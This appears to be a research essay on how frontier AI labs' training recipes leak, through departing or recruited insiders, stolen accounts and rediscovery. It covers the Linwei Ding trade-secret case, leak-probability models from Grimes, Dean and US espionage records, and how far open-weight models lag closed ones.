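Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, was found guilty of economic espionage. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and began founding another. The pages covered Google's chips, networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They did not contain the recipe for a model, although training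 a large model requires machines of this kind.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, an offence that requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence on that point but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September he sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

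Both sides have appealed. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is challenging his conviction, and Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the government wants the espionage counts reinstated. The State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company and four other Chinese firms in October 2026, but no court has ruled that those firms stole anything.

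Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, as Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports. The jury rejected this defence, but the more people a company lets see a document, the harder it may be to convince a court that the company took reasonable steps to protect it.

Google did not become suspicious of Ding until December 2023, according to Tweak.dk's *Tidligere Google-ingeniør tiltalt for tyveri af AI-hemmeligheder*, a Danish report on the original charges. That was about 19 months after the uploads began and at least seven months after they stopped, even though Google had long experience of security and hundreds of files had left its network.

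Prosecutions are a poor sample of how recipes leave, because copied files give prosecutors evidence to show a jury. An employee who leaves and explains a training method from memory is far less likely to end up in court, so the absence of such cases doesn't mean that this is rare.

### Recruited and coerced insiders

An insider who works for an adversary can deliver more than someone who has left, because he still has access. He can look up a missing detail, answer follow-up questions and report changes to the recipe.

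Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several ways an adversary might recruit an insider, including bribery, blackmail and long-term romantic relationships. Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow, did it for money, while Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who spied for Cuba, acted on her political views. An intelligence service may also train its own candidate and help them get hired.

Growth therefore exposes a lab by giving outsiders more employees to approach and more vacancies in which to plant a candidate. If the estimates of its headcount are right, Anthropic hired at least 3,300 people in the year to September 2026, and screening each of them well would have been a large task.

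A careful insider opens only the files his job already lets him open. Monitoring may catch unusual behaviour, such as a sudden interest in another team's work, but the RAND researchers say planted employees remain difficult to detect even under the second-strictest of their five levels of protection. The researchers' main defence at that level is to limit what any one person can see.

The *compromised share* is the fraction of holders who are passing secrets to an adversary at a given time. Probably nobody outside the intelligence services knows it for any lab, and the services may not know it either. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, said he assumed that China had fully penetrated the American labs and received nightly downloads of their research, but he offered no evidence. The lack of a public case does little to prove that the labs have not been penetrated, since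 a successful operation would look the same from outside as no operation. Ding's case does not settle the question either, because the judge found too little evidence that he meant to help the Chinese government when he took the files.

### Stolen accounts

Someone who takes over an employee's account can see whatever that employee is allowed to see, which may include training code, internal documents and months of chat messages. That is more text than anyone could memorise. But written records contain less of the judgement that experienced engineers bring, and the thief can't easily ask what an unexplained setting is for.

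The risk from stolen passwords depends on how many accounts can open the recipe, whether or not their owners understand it, because an administrator's password is as useful to a thief as a researcher's. At OpenAI, the relevant figure would be the estimated 500 to 2,500 people who can read the training code.

A recipe can leak if just one of the people who know it is careless. According to figures cited in RAND's earlier study, 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes, and 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub expose a password or similar secret. These figures describe office workers and programmers in general, and AI labs may do better. Drafts of conference talks may also contain parts of the recipe, with less protection than the code.

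If an AI assistant can open more of the codebase than its users can, a thief with a junior employee's account might learn more than that employee was supposed to know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration of a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that could expose code from private repositories.

A lab is more likely to notice a leak through a stolen account than one through a conversation, because its systems can record who opened which file, when and from where. A login from an unfamiliar device or the copying of an entire repository may raise an alarm, but the theft of a few paragraphs probably won't. Researchers may read far more than that in a morning, so a thief who opens one design document from a researcher's account could leave records that look like normal work.

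## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of people

A secret can leak through any one person who talks, changes jobs, is recruited by an outsider or has a password stolen, so a group keeps a secret only if every member does. Many conclude that thousands of people cannot keep a secret, because at least one of them is bound to boast, need money or fall out with a manager.

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Hagen (2022) notes that versions of the argument that widely shared secrets leak apparently go back to Machiavelli. People now use it mostly to dismiss conspiracy theories, saying that if the story were true, someone would have talked. Hagen thinks this remark often expresses disbelief rather than offering evidence. He has a point, because the argument doesn't specify how likely each person is to leak. A million people who each had a one-in-a-billion chance of leaking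 per year would almost certainly keep a secret for a year.

### The formula for a single pool of holders

Let N be the number of holders and p the *leak rate*, the chance per holder per year that the secret gets out through that person. A holder gets through a year without leaking with probability 1 − p. If the holders behave independently, all N of them get through t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). For small p this is almost exactly exp(−Npt), so the chance of at least one leak is

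L = 1 − exp(−Npt)

The chance of a leak depends only on Npt, the product of the number of holders, each holder's yearly chance of leaking, and the number of years. A thousand people keeping a secret for one year run the same risk as a hundred keeping it for ten, since both are 1,000 holder-years. While Npt is well below one, the chance of a leak is roughly Npt, so doubling the number of holders roughly doubles the risk. A leak becomes more likely than not when Npt reaches about 0.7, and the chance passes 95% when Npt reaches 3.

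Holder-years can be summed even when the number of holders changes. A lab that grows steadily from 1,000 holders to 2,000 over a year accumulates about 1,500 holder-years, plus those of any former employees who still remember something valuable.

Few people who accept the assumption of independence would dispute this arithmetic. People disagree about p, and published figures allow three very different estimates of it.

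### Three scandals and a rate of four in a million

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) asked whether scientists could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. He estimated p from three real scandals that insiders had exposed. The first was PRISM, a US National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them after doctors knew that it worked. The third was unsound forensic testing at the FBI, which the agent Frederic Whitehurst made public in 1998.

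For each case, Grimes used the number of people involved and the number of years before exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. PRISM was exposed after six years, which gives a rate of about ln 2 ÷ 6 = 0.116 per year for the whole agency, or about four in a million per year for each of its 30,000 people.

| Case | People counted | Years to exposure | Estimated p, per person per year |
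|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The unit of Grimes's leak estimates is easy to get wrong. He at one point describes his lowest figure as the expected number of fatal leaks "for a conspiracy", but his equations work only if the figure is the chance of a fatal leak per person per year.

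His formula also differs slightly from the one above. He calculates the chance that at least one of N people leaks within a year, 1 − (1 − p)^N, and uses it as the group's yearly leak rate. The two formulas agree closely for groups of a few thousand. But his rate can never exceed one leak a year, however large the group, so the chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%. This is why he finds that a hoax with 411,000 participants would last 3.68 years, while the simpler formula gives about 1.8.

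### Testing the claim about a thousand people

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable and prone to failure". He uses the lowest of the three rates in his other calculations, to favor the conspirators as much as possible. At that rate, 1,000 people have about a 0.4% chance of exposure per year. The chance is 4% over ten years and reaches 50% after about 170 years.

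Grimes's estimates of how long a group can keep a secret depend on what chance of exposure counts as failure. In one part of the paper, he sets it at 5%. The largest group that stays within that limit is about 2,500 people for five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century. A group of 1,000 passes it after about twelve and a half years. Elsewhere he calls failure imminent when the chance passes 95%, which would take the same group more than 700 years.

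The figure of 1,000 therefore depends on the choice of one rate, a period of a little over a decade and a low tolerance for risk. The claim is much more reasonable with the FBI rate, which Grimes left out of his main calculations. At that rate, a secret held by 1,000 people would have about a 22% chance of exposure each year and an even chance within three years.

For a recipe that matters for a year or two, the low rate implies less than a 1% chance that a group of 1,000 people leaks it. Taken at face value, the best-known mathematical argument against widely held secrets would therefore reassure a frontier lab.

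### What the critics found

Grimes's paper appeared on 26 January 2016. Three days later, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of its curves were impossible. Where conspirators died off over time, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out rose and then fell, which can't happen because a leak can't be undone.

Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the faulty equation with one that adds up the risk year by year, much like the holder-years above. The correction doesn't change the results for groups of constant size. For a single event whose participants grow old and die, the original 5% limit was about 650 people, and the corrected limit is about 1,328 people within ten years. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, keeps the corrected form and describes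 the process as memoryless, meaning that a secret that has lasted nine years is no safer in its tenth.

The choice of cases is a more serious problem than the equation, because all three are secrets that came out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn’t Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares this to judging toupees only by the ones people notice, which are the bad ones. Hagen, following the philosopher David Coady, adds that nobody can correct for the missing cases, because nobody can list secrets that have never come out. If nine programmes of similar size and age stayed hidden for every one that Grimes counted, the true value of p would be about a tenth of his.

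Grimes acknowledges this possible bias but argues that the true rate is probably higher than his estimate because his headcounts were so generous. He cites Watergate as a small conspiracy that came out quickly, but that example has the same problem because it also came out.

His reply about headcounts is stronger. He counted all 30,000 NSA employees, though he thought far fewer knew about PRISM. If 1,000 knew, the same method gives a rate of 123 in a million per person per year, thirty times higher. In the FBI case, 28 analysts did the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Counting only them gives a rate of 0.44%, more than a thousand times his lowest figure. The selection of cases raises the estimate and the headcounts lower it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

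Chance would make the rate uncertain even if PRISM had not been selected for having been exposed. One exposure in its 180,000 person-years is compatible, at 90% confidence, with any rate from about 0.3 to 17 per million person-years. In the comments on the paper, Martin Robbins objected that nobody could derive a general rate from three cases when one figure was more than 50 times the others. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, answered that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest.

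Hagen also doubts that the three cases resemble each other or what Grimes wanted to measure. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret from doctors. Hagen cites another philosopher, M Dentith, who observed that Snowden, Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun, who exposed Tuskegee, had taken no part in the wrongdoing but found out about it and objected. Hagen accepts only part of this criticism, because all three worked in or for the institutions concerned.

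Grimes's low rate is per employee, including employees who knew nothing, so applying it to an AI lab means counting the whole staff. For OpenAI's estimated 4,500 to 7,000 employees, it gives about a 2% to 3% chance of public exposure a year. Multiplying it by only the few hundred people who know part of the recipe in detail would understate the risk, because that leaves out colleagues who stumble on a secret.

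### The compromised share

Dean estimates what share of employees with privileged access are compromised, counting both spies and people who leak under coercion. For the leading US company, he starts at 0.5%, which he calls roughly consistent with the rate among the 1,000 most important staff of the Manhattan Project, and expects the share to peak at 1% in 2026.

If q is the compromised share and each holder is equally likely to be compromised, the chance that at least one of N holders is compromised is

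C = 1 − (1 − q)^N

| Holders | Expected number compromised at q = 0.5% | Chance of at least one at q = 0.5% | Chance of at least one at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 63% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 22% | 39% |

These numbers are much worse for a lab than Grimes's. To bring the chance of having at least one spy below 5%, it would have to limit the recipe to ten people if 0.5% of employees are spies, or five if 1% are. Cutting the number of holders from 1,000 to 200 removes four-fifths of the expected spies, but the chance that at least one remains is still above 50%. After polling security professionals, Dean also thinks it likely that a top-priority state operation would have at least one spy or coerced person among 200 closely watched employees.

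The formula has no time term, because q describes a single moment. Comparing q with a yearly rate requires knowing how long compromised employees stay in place. If they stay two years on average, a steady share of 0.5% requires about 0.25% of holders to become compromised each year, which is about 600 times Grimes's lowest rate.

The 99% in the table is only as reliable as the 0.5% estimate of q used to calculate it. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.95%, so its average is still 0.5%. The chance of at least one compromised person then falls to about 70% among 1,000 holders and about 47% among 200. A forecaster who is unsure of q should be less sure that someone is compromised than the table suggests, even if 0.5% is the right average.

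### Known spies among people with security clearances

US records allow a third estimate. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for a US Defense Department research centre, lists 209 Americans who committed or attempted espionage or related offences in those years. Most passed secrets to foreign governments, but the total includes people who leaked to the press. Of the 209, 62 held no security clearance when they began, and the status of nine is unknown. That leaves 138 with a clearance, of whom 50 began in the 1980s and 37 between 1990 and 2015.

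The size of the cleared population is available for some years:

- GAO's *Information Security* (1989), a report by the US government's audit office, gives about 3.2 million people at the end of 1987, about 13% fewer than in 1985, which implies about 3.7 million in the earlier year.
- The Moynihan Commission, a US inquiry into government secrecy, gives more than 3.2 million for 1993.
- The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* gives a peak of 5.1 million in 2013 and about 4.2 million in 2015.

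Dividing the number of known offenders by these populations gives about 1.5 new offenders per million cleared people per year in the 1980s, and 0.3 to 0.4 between 1990 and 2015. Among 1,000 people, the chance of a new offender is about 0.15% a year at the earlier rate and under 0.05% at the later one. Both are below Grimes's lowest figure.

People with higher clearance commit offences at a somewhat higher rate. Between 1990 and 2015, 26 people with Top Secret access began an offence, or one a year. If the 1.36 million Top Secret holders at the start of the 2016 fiscal year were typical of the period, the rate was about 0.7 per million holders a year. ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a top secret security clearance* (2022) gives a similar total of 1.3 million holders for 2019.

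Rates for the general public are lower still. The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank, estimated that between 1990 and 2019 a native-born American had a 1 in 13.1 million chance per year of committing espionage and being identified. For foreign-born residents, the chance was 1 in 2.2 million. At the higher rate, a group of 1,000 would average one identified spy every 2,200 years. Neither figure helps a lab much, because most people in both groups know nothing a foreign government wants.

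All these rates count only people who were caught and whose cases became public. Herbig has no doubt that there are more. Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer, had worked for Cuban intelligence for 30 years when her indictment became public in 2013. Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife Gwendolyn also spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009. Some people who began spying after 2000 may still be active, so the fall in the rate since the 1980s could partly reflect the time it takes to catch spies. The 1980s also had an unusual number of young service members who volunteered to spy, many of them unsuccessfully.

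Undetected spies are unlikely to explain the whole gap between these rates and Dean's. If 0.5% of the 4.2 million people with clearances in 2015 had been compromised, the United States would have had about 21,000 spies at once. A better explanation is that a clearance only makes someone eligible to see secrets, and most people who hold one see little that an intelligence service would pay much for. A foreign government has more reason to concentrate on 1,000 people who know something exceptionally valuable than to spread its effort evenly over millions of clearance holders. It therefore makes sense that Dean uses the Manhattan Project's most important staff as a comparison, though the comparison rests on very few spies.

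### Public exposure and covert transfer

The results are so far apart because each estimate is for a different event. The last row of the table reuses the earlier assumption that 10% of holders leave each year and half of those who leave join competitors.

| Event | Basis | Rate per person per year | Chance in a year with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider exposes a scandal, low case | Grimes | 4 in a million | 0.4% |
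| An insider exposes a scandal, high case | Grimes | 245 in a million | 22% |
| A person with a clearance begins espionage and is later identified, 1980s | Calculated from Herbig | 1.5 in a million | 0.15% |
| At least one person is compromised by a rival state | Dean | A share of 0.5% at any moment | 99% |
| A holder moves to a competitor | Assumption | 5% | Practically certain |

The same lab might have almost no chance of its recipe appearing in a newspaper, be almost certain to lose parts of it to competitors, and face an uncertain but possibly very high chance that a foreign state is copying it.

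Motive is one reason for the difference. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst acted because they thought their institutions were doing wrong. Nobody has that kind of reason to publish a learning-rate rule, so Grimes's rate may overstate the chance that a recipe is exposed publicly. But someone who wants money or a better job has a reason to pass a recipe on privately.

A person exposing a scandal has to convince the public. Hagen gives examples of reported confessions about the assassination of John F. Kennedy that never turned a conspiracy theory into accepted fact. Someone leaking a training recipe has to convince only one buyer, who can test the claim by training a small model, so a hint that would make a poor news story may be enough.

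Grimes counts PRISM as a secret that lasted six years. His figure would be the same if a foreign intelligence service had learned of it in the second year. His data therefore cannot show how often secrets pass quietly to a state, and they do not contradict Dean's estimate.

### Holders are neither independent nor alike

Both formulas assume that holders leak independently and with the same probability. But spies often have accomplices or are recruited by people they know. Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's study who had no clearance, 21 had an accomplice who did. Velazquez recruited her friend Ana Montes, who became the top analyst on Cuba at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Of the people who began spying after 1990 and were recruited, about 40% were recruited by family or friends.

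If spies come in groups, a lab is less likely to have any, provided the average number stays the same. With 200 holders and a compromised share of 0.5%, the expected number of compromised people is one. If people are compromised independently, the chance of at least one spy is about 63%. If spies always come in pairs, the expected number of pairs is a half, and the chance falls to about 39%. But a pair does more damage than a single spy, because two people can cover more of a recipe.

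Some people are also more likely to leak than others. Grimes accepts that p varies with how committed people are to the secret. Hagen cites Fletcher Prouty, a former liaison officer between the US military and the CIA, who thought that professional secret-keepers were far more reliable than political operatives. AI researchers come from a culture of publication, so a leak rate based on the intelligence services may be too low for them.

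How much such differences matter depends on how a leak begins. About 60% of the offenders who began after 1990 were volunteers. A lab with more employees has more potential volunteers, and the formulas describe this case fairly well. Recruitment depends more on how hard an adversary tries and how well it chooses its targets.

Suppose each holder has an independent 1% chance of being willing to help an adversary. An adversary that approaches 20 holders at random has a 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, chance of finding at least one willing holder, whether the lab has 1,000 holders or 100. An adversary that can recognise willing holders, perhaps from their debts or grievances, needs only one to exist. The chance of that is almost 100% among 1,000 holders and 63% among 100. Reducing the number of holders therefore helps most against an adversary that can recognise the willing ones, although that adversary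 may still have a good chance of success.

An adversary may also bypass the holders completely. Dean thinks a relatively amateur attempt could succeed, for example with a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner. If h is the yearly rate of leaks that do not depend on the number of holders, the formula becomes

L = 1 − exp(−(Np + h)t)

With illustrative values of 0.1% for p and 0.3 for h, a lab with 1,000 holders has a 73% chance of a leak within a year. The chance is 30% with 50 holders and 26% with none. Once few people know a lab's recipe, reducing that number further achieves little unless the lab also protects its servers, offices and accounts.

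## How long a recipe stays worth keeping

The longer people have to keep a secret, the more likely it is to leak. The participants in a faked moon landing would have to keep quiet for the rest of their lives, but a lab whose technique will be obsolete in six months needs its staff to keep quiet only for that long.

A secret's *shelf life* is how long it stays valuable. A leak can shorten it, but it also ends when rivals find the technique themselves, read about it, work it out from a product, copy its effects or adopt something better, none of which requires an insider.

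### What ends a secret's value without a leak

Labs work on the same problems with similar tools, so they often reach the same answers. In 2022, Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, a method for dividing a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. Buck writes in *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew them. He doesn't say whether each company worked the laws out itself or heard about them from someone else.

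Publication ended that advantage for all three companies at once. A lab can't prevent this, because a competitor may publish a technique the lab has been guarding. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, credits DeepSeek with two notable inventions, GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning) and MLA (a form of attention). DeepSeek described both openly, so any lab that had found something equivalent gained nothing by continuing to keep it secret.

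Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders may infer part of a model's architecture from its benchmark results, outputs and response times, whereas a subtle training trick leaves no obvious trace. Seeing a result helps competitors even if they can't tell how it was achieved, because they learn that it is possible and worth paying for. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect. One small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

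Distillation reduces the value of a recipe without revealing it. A developer sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that companies routinely do this with their own models, as Google does to make its fast Gemini Flash models. Using another company's model this way to build a competitor breaks that company's terms of service. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models that it judged to be distillation. The figures are Anthropic's own, but Toner, a former OpenAI board member, considers the evidence for the practice strong.

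Distillation takes only a modest amount of text. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Smaller copies perform worse. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scores 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scores 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scores 33.8%. From this and other patchy evidence, the essay tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs by several times. It can't replace the follower's own reinforcement learning, and a lab can block it by keeping its best model to itself.

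A better method can also replace the old one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, thanks to better algorithms. If that pace continues, a secret that cuts computing needs by a factor g is worth about

T = 8 × log₂(g) months

of ordinary progress. A trick that halves the cost of training is worth eight months, one that saves 30% is worth about four, and a set of tricks worth a factor of ten is worth about 27. The formula is crude because progress is uneven and some inventions last. Developers still use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and build their improvements on top of it.

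### How far behind the followers are

Nobody can observe when a secret stops being valuable, but researchers can measure how long other developers take to match a closed lab's model. The best-documented comparison is with *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download.

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model in the world on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. This test is lenient, since an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. When Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

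Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Closed labs also don't always release their most capable models.

Other measurements fall in a similar range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), on yaroslavvb's personal site, compares models on an index from the company Artificial Analysis. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on hacking tasks. Its American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, adds results for hacking and for reasoning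 about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Comparison | Open-weight lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking tasks, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
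| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

These lags are a poor measure of how long a recipe stays worth keeping secret. They begin when a closed lab releases a model, but the lab's employees have to keep the secret from the day they discover it. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck. The lags also measure what a model can do, which a follower can match with a different and more expensive recipe. In that case, the original recipe keeps some of its value.

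### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1. Reasoning models work through a problem in a long series of written steps before they answer, and they learn to do this largely through reinforcement learning. Buck writes that the project, then called Q*, existed by November 2023. The press reported the name that month but gave no usable account of the method. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, so it kept the capability to itself for about ten months while hiring rapidly.

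After OpenAI released a preview of o1, anyone could see what a reasoning model could do. OpenAI published few details of the training and showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. DeepSeek released a conventional model, DeepSeek-V3, on 26 December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's preview. It published R1's weights and a description of the method. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and its speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. Several other labs also produced reasoning models within months of o1.

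*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which analyzes results on a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but finds that it did not fully catch up. By the same analysis, open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. DeepSeek had reproduced the idea in four months, but reaching working quality took longer.

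Accounts differ on how DeepSeek managed this. The newsletter Interconnects credits it with turning to reasoning models faster than many American companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute the success of V3 and R1 partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation from reasoning models. Toner describes detailed accusations of distillation, but these came out in 2026 and concern Claude, so they don't settle how DeepSeek trained R1. No public evidence identifies an OpenAI employee who passed on the method, though a successful covert leak would leave none.

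The timing is better explained by rediscovery than by a leak. For ten months, more and more people at OpenAI knew about the project, but no rival released anything comparable. Several did soon after o1's release. If knowledge of the method had been spreading through parties and job moves, some imitators should have appeared earlier. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about the technique, which suggests that its staff overestimated how much had leaked. However, rivals may have heard the rumours and held off spending heavily on the idea until o1 proved that it worked.

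One secret that held for ten months is weak evidence about leak rates in general. If each of 1,000 people had a 0.1% chance of leaking per year, the group would still have a 43% chance of keeping a secret for ten months.

### What the secrets are worth

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected such secrets to become much more valuable. He argued that better algorithms contributed about as much to AI progress as bigger computers did, with efficiency improving roughly threefold a year and new ways of using models adding further gains. Until about 2022 nearly all of these methods were public, so any company with enough money could build a fairly good model. The leading labs then stopped publishing, and academic researchers contributed little at the frontier. He thought developers would soon run short of text to train on, so the next advances would come from reinforcement learning and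 synthetic data and would be known only inside the labs.

He therefore expected American labs to be years ahead by default, with an advantage equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power. For comparison, he thought US export controls on chips had perhaps tripled Chinese labs' computing costs. The American lead depended on the secrets not leaking, and he predicted that without much better security, key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months.

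Buck thinks AI companies don't have much "secret sauce". His best argument is that open-weight models stay close to closed ones even though their developers have less computing power and worse data. If those two disadvantages explain most of the gap, secret algorithms can explain only a little of it. Open-weight developers also reveal a good deal about how they use reinforcement learning. The important past secrets he can name, such as the Chinchilla laws and the training behind o1, are now largely public, and he suspects there are fewer like them today.

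He estimates an insider's lead at 2.5 months, meaning that the private information he would get as an employee of a frontier company would help him about as much as seeing now what he will know in 2.5 months. The employees he asked gave similar answers. But he was measuring information that helps to make AI go well, and he ranks algorithms as the least important part of it, so a learning-rate rule that saved a company millions of dollars might add nothing to his figure. He is also a well-connected researcher who already hears industry gossip, so a typical outsider would be further behind.

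A rough calculation puts the two views in the same units. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year and growth in frontier training compute at about fivefold, which together make a factor of 15. On that trend, a tenfold advantage is worth about 10 months and a hundredfold advantage about 20. Epoch says that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. If followers have a tenth of the leaders' computing power and distillation saves them a factor of four, then:

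- The shortage of computing power puts them about 10 months behind.
- Distillation recovers about 6 of those months.
- The expected lag, with no secrets at all, is about 4 months.

The measured lags range from about three to seven months. A seven-month lag leaves about three months to be explained by secrets and better data, which corresponds to a factor of two. If benchmarks overstate the ability of open-weight models and the true lag is ten months, the factor is about four. The inputs are uncertain, especially the saving from distillation, but they would have to be badly wrong for followers to lack secrets worth a factor of 10 to 100.

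The evidence since 2024 therefore favours Buck on the size of the gap. Aschenbrenner's "next couple years" have passed, and the average lag in Epoch's index has grown from three months to four. Cloutier and colleagues think the open-weight models of summer 2026, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed at most a small amount to Kimi K3. If so, secrets and computing power together explain even less of the gap than assumed in the calculation.

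A small gap doesn't show that the secrets were worth little when they were new. The calculation measures only what followers still lack, so it leaves out valuable secrets that have already leaked. Aschenbrenner could say that the labs failed to diverge because they let their secrets out, as he had warned. Some evidence supports this. According to Toner, an attacker entered OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took proprietary information about how it develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading labs.

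A commenter on Buck's post describes a third possibility. Their impression is that labs have kept many trade secrets from public researchers, and that far more information passes between labs than from labs to open-weight developers. If so, the small gap might mean that distillation helps open-weight models more than Buck thinks, that those models are worse than they look, or that the secrets don't matter much.

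A lab could help decide between these explanations by recording when each of its unpublished techniques turned up in a competitor's technical report, and whether the competitor had hired anyone who knew it. No lab appears to have released such a record.

### The chance of a leak over a short life

Whichever explanation is right, employees have to keep most algorithmic secrets for months or a couple of years. For o1 the period was about 14 months, ten before release and four after. The leak formula gives these chances for a group of 1,000 holders:

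| Chance of leaking, per person per year | Basis | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | Grimes, low case | 0.1% | 0.4% | 2% |
| 245 in a million | Grimes, high case | 6% | 22% | 71% |
| 0.1% | Illustration | 22% | 63% | 99% |

At the illustrative rate, 1,000 people would almost certainly fail to keep a secret for five years, but they would have a nearly four in five chance of keeping it for three months.

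A leak also has to come early enough to be useful. The recipient must train a model with the stolen technique, which takes about three months in Epoch's example. If S is the secret's shelf life and d is this delay, the chance of a useful leak is

L = 1 − exp(−Np(S − d))

With 1,000 holders, a rate of 0.1% and a delay of three months, the chance is 8% for a secret that lasts four months and 60% for one that lasts fourteen months.

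Over five years a lab will have many secrets, and at the same rate at least one will almost certainly leak. But if the lab replaces each secret after six months, each has a 39% chance of leaking before it is replaced, even without allowing for the delay. About six of the ten secrets it uses over the five years would survive. The share of secrets that leak while they still matter is more useful to a lab than the chance that something eventually leaks.

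A short shelf life helps much less against an insider who is already working for an adversary, because that person can pass on each new technique as soon as they learn it. On Dean's estimate of the compromised share, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 holders include at least one such person, whether the secret lasts three months or five years. The adversary is then delayed only by the time it takes to train a model. If training takes three months and a technique has a shelf life of four months, even an adversary who learns it immediately gets about one month of use before everyone else catches up.

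## Headcounts and leaks in past state secret programs

Estimates of how often widely shared secrets leak rest on very few cases. Government programs add some more, because several employed thousands of people and later opened their files. For each program, it matters how many people worked on it, how many knew the central secret, how long the secret held, and whether the public or an adversary learned it. The best-documented case is the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Dean's estimate that 0.5% of a leading lab's key staff are compromised is also based on this project.

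### The Manhattan Project's workforce

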